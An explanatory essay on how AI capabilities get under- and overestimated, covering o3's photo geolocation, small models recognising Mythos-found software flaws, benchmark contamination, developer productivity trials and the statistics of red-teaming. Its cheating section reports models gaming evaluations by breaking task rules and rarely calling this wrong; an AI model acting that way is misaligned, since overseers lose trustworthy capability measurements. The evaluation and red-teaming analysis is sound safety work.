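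Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes a trial of her prompt on six pictures, five of them private photos that weren't online. From a photo of rocks and a home-made flag, o3 correctly placed the scene within a few kilometres of Gorak Shep in Nepal. Its guess for a featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border was in the right region, about 110 miles off. But it placed a Californian dormitory in Ohio, a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and the house with that lawn in Minnesota, and it mistook a close-up of the Mekong for the Ganges. Other users also had mixed results. In one trial reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, o3 identified a Costa Rican resort exactly but placed a photo of Buffalo, New York, in South Wales, 5,500 km away. A GeoGuessr master lost to o3 only narrowly, and some other people beat its score on the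 same pictures.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how accurately the model could locate 50 street-level pictures of people in front of homes in the United States. The model's guess was within a mile of the true location for 60% of the pictures and within five miles for 84%. A real stalker would get somewhat less accurate results, because the researchers tried four prompts on each picture and kept the most accurate guess, and a stalker wouldn't know which guess that was.

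A year later, *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) compared Piper's prompt with a short, ordinary one by having o3 locate 200 outdoor and indoor photos with each. The median error was 83 km with the short prompt and 102 km with Piper's, so her careful wording had not brought out any extra ability. The photos were mostly of roads and landscapes, which are harder to place than American streets. The same post reports median errors of 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. The test can't show whether these newer models lack the ability or OpenAI's further training made them show less of it. Either way, someone who tested only the newest model would have missed what o3 could do.

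The post also says that the ability went unnoticed for two weeks. Two weeks is probably an overestimate, because Luo and colleagues had collected their pictures, run their tests and released their study before the end of April.

OpenAI had considered this danger in its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. The company warned that a model could reveal the location of people who didn't want others to know it, but judged that GPT-4V usually couldn't do better than name the city. According to Luo and colleagues, the safety report for o3 omitted the subject, although o3 was far more precise. Of these cases, this is the clearest failure to test for a risk the developer already knew about, and a better scaffold or larger token budget would not have prevented it.

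### Small models and the Mythos flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and limited access to the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that, to a large extent, existing models could already have found those flaws. If so, people had been underestimating those models. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws with many different models, so the company stood to gain from this conclusion.

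Fort chose two of the flaws that Anthropic had presented, extracted the code that contained them and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight recognised the simpler flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. One model fully explained the more difficult flaw, in OpenBSD, and another came close. Fort said he hadn't shown that these models could find the flaws by themselves in a large body of software.

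At a reader's suggestion, he also gave the models the corrected FreeBSD code. His published results cover six models, with three runs each. All six found the flaw in the original code every time. They also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code, and only one model was right in all three of its runs. A report from such a model is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. Suppose one function in 100 is flawed, and the models report a flaw in every flawed function and in two-thirds of the others. Then only about 1.5% of their reports would be true, barely better than picking functions at random. The real rate of false alarms is probably lower, because corrected code looks more like flawed code than most code does, but the 8 out of 8 result means little unless that rate is known.

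*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another company that sells security software, tested the comparison with less help for the models. Semgrep gave five released models the whole file containing each flaw and had each model look for the flaw eight times. None of the 80 answers was completely correct, and only three named the right function as the main problem. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them just that function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the function and an important part of the problem in all eight runs. Semgrep thought Fort's prompts had given away too much.

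Semgrep's test could itself understate what the models can do, since it used one simple prompt and few attempts. GPT-5.4 listed the right FreeBSD function first in two of its eight whole-file runs. If its true rate is 25%, ten runs would have a 94% chance of finding the function at least once, though someone would still have to separate it from the false alarms. AISLE later reported that an automatic system had found the FreeBSD flaw again without being told where to look, but it did not report the same for the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security, a third company in this market, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to examine software piece by piece and reported that the models could reproduce, or at least make progress on, a range of the Mythos findings. The Decoder points out that AISLE and Vidoc both left open the possibility that Mythos was still better at building working attacks.

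Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the newer model accounts for most of the gain. On a test of turning flaws into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The newer model isn't better at everything, however. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 setups by the share of known flaws of one type that it found, and an older Claude model found 69% more. Semgrep warns that it scored Mythos by a different method from the others and that Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once.

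Models already in public use could apparently recognise some of these flaws when somebody pointed them to the right code, and people may not have appreciated this before April 2026. No one has shown that those models could have found the harder flaws unaided. To show that, researchers would have to build the search system without knowing the flaws in advance, then count its false alarms as well as the flaws it found.

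### Searches that found nothing

Known cases of late discovery are mostly successes, because a researcher who spends a month trying to raise a model's score and gains nothing usually moves on without publishing. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show how often such searches succeed. Ten famous discoveries could have come from 20 serious searches, a success rate of 50%, or from 1,000, a success rate of 1%. A low score would deserve little trust at the first rate, but more at the second.

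Studies of successful searches also report some that failed. Kojima and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought no real improvement on easy sums or common-sense questions. Turtayev and colleagues tried an agent that explored several lines of attack at once, but it solved no more exercises than their simpler one. Glazunov and Brand left Mistral's models out of their results because they couldn't get the scaffold to work reliably with them. METR tried to improve GPT-4's performance but got no statistically significant gain. The test of Piper's prompt took only about six hours and $15, yet the test's author found that nobody had tested the prompt while it was famous.

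The record also omits abilities that nobody has looked for. If Piper had not been playing a guessing game, o3's skill might have stayed unknown for longer, and developers replace most models within a year. Criminals who discover a useful ability have good reason to keep it secret. Late discoveries could therefore be more common than the famous cases suggest, even though people choose those cases in a way that makes them look more typical than they are.

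The cases establish that a low score can be badly wrong, since one well-documented example is enough to show this and the reruns by Glazunov and Brand provide one. There is weaker evidence that abilities emerge "long after" release. Among the uncontested cases with unchanged weights, the delay ranges from days for o3 to about seven months for GPT-4 Turbo.

The cases are also a poor guide to how large future surprises will be. The biggest gains came from letting models reason, use tools and try again. Tests of agents now usually allow reasoning and tools, so a tester in 2026 is less likely to miss 60 or 70 points for the same reasons. Surprises like o3's are harder to rule out, because good elicitation won't reveal an ability that the tests don't cover.

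Published accounts of the six cases describe no attack, theft or stalking that resulted from the discovery. Better arithmetic and chess pose no direct danger. The early security results came from exercises much easier than real attacks, and the people who made the discoveries published them instead of exploiting them. But a stalker could immediately use a model's ability to work out where a photo was taken, and the victim would rarely learn how the stalker had found the address. The lack of documented harm is fairly good evidence that these surprises were not catastrophic, but it is little evidence about the effects of an equally large surprise in a model whose known abilities are already close to dangerous.

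### What a fair count would need

A fair count would begin with a list of models and abilities that researchers had fixed in advance, so that surprising results couldn't decide what went on it. For each pair of a model and an ability, they would record the score at release and keep the exact version of the model. Some time later, perhaps after six months and again after two years, they would test the same version with the best methods then available and a budget that a realistic user could afford. They would publish every result, including the failures. The number of interest is then

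late-discovery rate = pairs that reach a set level on retesting / all pairs retested that were below it at release

Testing 40 models on 25 abilities gives 1,000 pairs. If 600 start below the level and 30 of those reach it within a year, the rate is 5%. Researchers should calculate the rate separately for dangerous abilities, where the numbers would be small. Even if none of 60 dangerous pairs reached the level, the true rate could still be 5%, since a rate that high would produce no discoveries in 60 independent tests about one time in 20. Real pairs wouldn't be independent, because a technique such as step-by-step reasoning can raise dozens of scores at once, so 1,000 real pairs provide less information than 1,000 independent pairs would.

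The count would also need controls that most of the historical cases lack. Researchers would have to repeat the original test with as many attempts as the new one, as Glazunov and Brand did, and confirm any gain on exercises that couldn't have been in the training data. The people designing a new scaffold would have to work without knowing the answers. Running the scaffold on a much weaker model would help check that the scaffold isn't supplying the skill. The count should also include downward corrections, such as a high score that disappears once somebody removes an unintended easy solution.

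Developers would have to keep old versions available for researchers to retest them. Researchers can retest a model with open weights indefinitely, but OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody outside the company can now check what else it could do.

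## How models come to be overestimated

Some late discoveries have also shown that models' scores were too high. This can happen because test questions leak into training data or because models take forbidden shortcuts. Many benchmarks also measure something narrower than their names suggest. People can even overestimate a model they use every day, as a group of experienced programmers did in 2025.

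### Questions the model has already seen

Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where many benchmarks and their answers also appear. A model that met a question in training may recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. Let p be the model's success rate on new questions, m its rate on questions it has seen, and c the share of the benchmark it has seen. Then

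measured score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

If a model solves 50% of new questions and 95% of familiar ones, and has seen a fifth of the benchmark in training, it scores 59%. It will still solve only 50% of the new questions that users bring to it. The same leak would add only 1 point to the score of a model that solves 90% of new questions, so contamination inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Testers outside the company rarely know how much of the benchmark a model has seen or how accurately it answers the questions it has seen.

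SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had both this problem and the opposite one. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which must then pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

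OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the benchmark's problems over 15 turns. In some cases, all three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the problem. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. These findings show that contamination happened, but not how much it raised the models' scores.

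OpenAI then examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best programmer. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

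About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. If no honest solution to any of them could pass, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a reader who concluded that models still failed on one real bug in five would have underestimated them. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added about 6 percentage points to its score. The two errors partly cancel out, so the total score doesn't show how large either one is.

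A third error affected Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on its own systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation's scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. Its earlier scores had therefore been too low for reasons unrelated to the questions. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

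### Cheating

Keeping test questions private prevents most contamination, but a model can still get credit for work it didn't do. The AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined attempted this in some of its runs on cyber tasks. The rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which the institute attributes to differences in how developers train their models. The institute used another model to detect the attempts, and since that monitor misses some, the true rates are probably higher.

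An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it succeeds and the testers don't notice. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing, and they know of no successful cheating in its published results, so frequent attempts aren't evidence that AISI's own scores are too high. Testers who skip this check can't rely on questioning the model instead, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Checking also takes time that testers may not have before a release. In the worst case, cheating can spoil a whole evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

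Even when testers catch every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 60 succeed honestly, 15 succeed by cheating and 25 fail. The success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 71% if those runs are left out. The 60% figure is about right if the model cheated only where it was stuck, but too low if it would have solved those tasks honestly. In a hacking test, a shortcut may also take real hacking skill, so a run that overstates the ability being tested can be evidence of a different one.

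### Benchmarks that measure less than their names suggest

Even a genuine score on new questions can mislead people about what a model is good for. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Designers often calibrate a benchmark to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with human workers. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the test.

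Judging whether a benchmark is sound takes work that few readers will do. Epoch reviews benchmarks one by one, and in October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced its verdicts on a new batch of eight in *The Epoch Brief*. One passed, three were flawed, and Epoch couldn't judge the other four because too little information had been disclosed. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. Flaws can also lower scores, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

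People can misjudge progress even with a carefully built measure such as METR's time horizon, because they often treat every tenfold increase as an equal amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks to see how difficulty for a model rises with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who treated the two steps as equal would have overestimated the progress in the first and underestimated it in the second.

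### The best answer and the usual one

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts works suits a user who can check the answers. A user who can't check them needs the model to be right every time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then in k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

For a model that is right 90% of the time, four attempts give 99.99% by the first measure and 66% by the second.

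Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference on easy questions. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts with text or images. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions, and a model has to answer consistently across repeated runs and across each family.

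The researchers tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and they got at least one answer right in every family of questions. When they had to succeed consistently, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

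The researchers selected questions that cause trouble, so the exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that failing it would look absurd. The same models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. The best models could answer every kind of question on the exam, so the failures don't point to missing abilities. Someone who saw one correct answer and assumed the next would also be correct would overestimate the model's reliability, even if they were right about its capability.

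### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Benchmarks leave out the work of the person using the model, who has to explain the task, read the output and fix the mistakes. METR included that work in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

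The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. This prevented them from saving the easy tasks for one condition or the other. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times. The researchers defined the effect as

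S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

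It is less certain that AI slowed the developers down than that they misjudged its effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data on the assumption that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in time taken, and the probability that AI slowed such developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. But even at the favourable end of METR's interval, tasks took 2% longer, and the developers would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points about how AI affected their own speed.

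The trial also tested only one way of using the models, so its result may not hold for other setups. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that better prompts, a better scaffold or fine-tuning might have produced a speedup in the same projects. They also warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming, where the developer may know the code less well than the AI does.

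### What METR found later

The models in that trial are now very old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

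METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

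This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives reason to doubt this, because developers were badly wrong about AI's overall effect. They could still be right about which tasks it helps with most. One developer described avoiding issues that would have taken 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI, a difference too large to explain as a mistaken impression. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

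METR's later work has not settled the size of the effect. In a survey it published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, a figure METR regards with scepticism. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports or require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Newer models evidently help more with this kind of task, but the experiment can't show how much either model helps because it had no group working without AI.

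### Uneven ability

People who can solve hard problems in a subject can nearly always solve easy ones, so a few questions are often enough to judge a person. Language models don't follow this pattern closely. The same model may solve a research problem in mathematics and miscount the mugs in a photograph. People tend to generalize from whichever result they see first, assuming that the model can count because it solved the problem, or doubting that it can do mathematics because it miscounted the mugs.

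An average score can overestimate a model on some tasks and underestimate it on others. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of tasks of one kind and 20% of another, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. Its score of 55% is 35 points too low for the first kind and 35 points too high for the second. If the dangerous tasks are of the first kind, the average makes the model look safer than it is.

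The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, which can lead people to overestimate a model in a particular subject. Lee breaks the number down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Anyone choosing a programming assistant by the overall score would have picked the weaker one.

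Ability can also fall from one model to the next. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even though their average scores are higher. Some of these declines may be due to chance. If two equally good models each make five attempts at a task they solve half the time, the newer one will do worse 38% of the time. Other declines could be real, since further training can weaken one skill while strengthening others.

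When a new model is actually worse than its predecessor at some tasks, testers who assume it can do everything the predecessor could will overestimate it. If they see it fail, they may instead conclude that no AI can do those tasks yet, although an older model that anyone can still use has already done them. This is a reason to keep testing old models for dangerous abilities after a better one appears.

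The unevenness is also getting harder to notice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's newest model was nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He wrote that these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. Anybody can spot a miscounted mug, but it may take an expert to notice a poor choice of research question in an otherwise excellent report.

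### Peak ability, reliability and real work

Whether people overestimate or underestimate models depends on what they are judging. The evidence suggests that people underestimate peak ability under good conditions, at least on private tasks where an agent can check its work. Scores in AISI's cyber tests were still rising at the largest budgets, and better scaffolds have raised the scores of unchanged models. Contamination and cheating can inflate scores, but testers can counter them by writing new questions and reading transcripts. Underestimation is harder to detect, because when a model fails only because nobody tried the right setup, the record looks like that of any other failure.

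Tests also run out of questions that are hard for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's software tasks as nearly saturated. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, more than double the figure for the model that led when she made her forecast. But the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. The 12-hour estimate could therefore be far too low, but at the lower limit, Opus 4.6 would have barely improved on its predecessor.

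Reliability is easier to overestimate, since people may take a model's best result as typical. Kelly and colleagues show that the gap between a model's best and typical results is still noticeable even in the best models of late 2026, but they didn't measure what people believe about the models. To design their exam, they first collected widely shared posts about models' elementary mistakes, and someone who knows AI mainly from such posts may well expect too little of it.

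The effect on real work is the hardest of the three to judge. Experienced developers and outside experts clearly overestimated it in early 2025, and models still do better on benchmarks than on messy work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two averaged 65% by the standards Hong and colleagues apply to human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

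Work that depends on judgment gives similar results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included such tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of its time horizons. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even when AI clearly speeds up one part of a job, the other parts can limit the overall gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

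However, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. If the estimate is roughly right, AI already had a large effect on at least one kind of real work, which someone relying on the 2025 trial would have missed.

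An error is systematic if a common cause pushes most estimates in the same direction. Tests tend to underestimate peak ability because testers search for the best setup and can fall short of it but never exceed it. It is therefore justified to say that careful tests of agents on new, private tasks systematically underestimate peak ability. That claim isn't justified for old public benchmarks, where contamination may add more points than poor elicitation removes. People commonly overestimate reliability when they generalise from a model's best results. For real work, the evidence doesn't justify claiming a systematic error in either direction, because the best controlled evidence of overestimation concerns models from early 2025 and later estimates are too uncertain to show how far expectations are off.

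These differences matter for judging danger because harmful projects depend on different kinds of ability. Somebody looking for a flaw in software can run a model a hundred times and keep the one attack that works, so the risk depends largely on the model's peak ability. Making a dangerous pathogen takes a long series of steps, many of which the person can't easily check, so a model that is usually right may still lead them to fail.

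## What red-teaming misses when capability is underestimated

Red-teaming means trying to make a model do harm to find dangers before others do. A red team can't try everything, so it has to choose what to look for, and its choice depends on what its members believe the model can do.

### Threats that never reach the list

Suppose a company fears that criminals will use its model to break into hospital networks. Its red team lists this threat and the abilities the criminals would need, such as finding flaws in old software. It then tests the model on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for the same abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind such a plan. The team has to assume that it has thought of every kind of attack a criminal could, that it has brought out the model's abilities well enough, and that a model that fails the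 proxy task can't do the real one. The last assumption is false if there is another way to do the harm.

If a red team thinks no current model could carry out some attack, it leaves that attack off its test plan, so no test result can correct the mistake. Overestimating the model is easier to correct, because the team runs the test and sees the model fail. A similar omission may have happened with working out where a photo was taken, a skill that OpenAI had judged to be limited in an earlier model and reportedly left out of its safety report for o3.

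Leaving out an unlikely threat can look like the rational choice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule for how much evidence a developer needs. Let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous in some respect, and let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice once the odds have fallen to 1/L, so tests that find nothing must multiply the odds by τ or less, where

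τ = 1 / (L × O)

If L is 100 and the starting odds are even, the tests must reduce the odds a hundredfold. If the developer instead starts from odds of 1 to 100, τ is 1 and the rule requires no testing. A developer who has set the starting odds far too low will therefore never run the test that would raise them.

Even when testers know which threat to test for, a good proxy task is hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new biology tests in which the model predicts the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. The experiments posed little or no risk, but OpenAI thinks that predicting their results requires some of the knowledge needed for dangerous work. Astra scored below every pass mark, though OpenAI calls these marks preliminary and set most of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts.

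OpenAI also retired an older test in which models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the low scores may be due more to the missing information about how many to name than to weak biology skills.

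### Weaker abilities as a warning

A company can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, so it judges whether further training is safe by looking for precursors, which are weaker abilities it expects to appear before the dangerous one. For example, Barnett and Thiergart think a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden back doors. If the precursor is absent, the company assumes it can safely continue for a while.

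Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability can fail. First, the dangerous ability may follow the precursor too quickly for a test to fall between them. Suppose the precursor appears when training compute reaches C and the dangerous ability at 3C, and the company tests whenever compute has grown fourfold. A test just before C finds nothing, and by the next test, at almost 4C, the model already has the dangerous ability. Second, there may be no gap, because a single improvement produces both abilities. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

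Poor elicitation shortens the warning further. In this example, if the testers' methods are too weak to detect the precursor before 5C, even constant testing would be too late. Underestimates also compound when testers combine results. Suppose a dangerous project has five independent steps and the model can do each one 80% of the time. It then has a 33% chance of completing all five, but testers who measured only 40% on each step would estimate that chance at 1%.

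The lack of a warning matters less if the company can test the finished model before anyone uses it. Thorough tests at that point could still find a dangerous ability that appeared suddenly, before outsiders could misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about models that act on their own, because they could do harm during training or while only the company's staff are using them.

### What a clean result rules out

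Suppose the threat is on the list and the red team makes 300 attempts without a single success. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

so the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures in use as the failure rate times the number of requests. At 1%, a million similar requests would produce 10,000 successful attacks. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 300 attempts can't show that.

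Kaur calculated how often a model would pass a test with no harmful answers, depending on how often it really gives them:

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
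| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If a model shows no failures on it, that is strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a very rare one.

When failures are rare, a more skilful attack helps more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 attempts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But a campaign in which an expert adapts each of a hundred prompts to the last reply counts as one trial, not a hundred. The team also has to check the 90% figure by trying its methods on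 a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, companies often build such models but almost never report the results of this check.

The 300 attempts may also be worth fewer than 300 if many are variations on the same prompt. With m variations per template and a correlation ρ between their results, n prompts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If the team wrote 12 templates with 25 variations each and the correlation is 0.1, its 300 prompts are worth about 88, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

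The bound does not hold if real users prompt differently from testers. Suppose 5% of attackers' requests come through a scaffold that no tester used, and half of those succeed. The overall success rate is then at least 2.5%, or 25,000 in a million, regardless of the results of the 300 attempts. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions. However, those questions came mostly from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests for comparison.

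Testers can partly allow for differences of scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes running the same query many times to find rare behaviour, then forecasting how often it will appear across far more queries.

It is harder to estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen. A classic method from 1953 divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs include 20 such kinds, the estimated chance that the next run will show a new one is 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that testers can recalculate after every run, stopping when it is low enough. In a trial on records of real coding sessions, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

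Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the test tasks match real use or differ from it in a known way. No correction can account for a kind of task that testers never include. The method also counts only failures that occur in the test, so poor elicitation will make the bound too low for users who can get more from the model.

### How late testers notice a threshold

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens as AI grows more dangerous and testers try to keep up. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the testers' estimate. Their model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Let r be the detection rate, which is higher for better tests. If r is constant and the true level of danger is d above a threshold, then

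chance that testers haven't noticed = e^(−r × d)

and the testers' estimate eventually settles at about 1/r below the true level.

In one example, the threshold is at level 5 and danger rises by one level per period. Good tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate take 1.5 periods, and have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it, even when danger reaches level 10. If testing nearly stops above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the level where testing drops off, even the good tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Testers who underestimate the models are likely to end up in this last situation, because they see no need for harder tests yet.

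Bova and colleagues also compare ways of spending a limited testing budget. Testing only slightly above the current estimate lets the underestimate grow, because each round starts from an estimate that was already too low. If testers test only at the threshold, they can't see capability approaching it and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. Their numbers are illustrative, and they found it difficult to work out detection rates from real tests, so their model can't show how late testers actually are.

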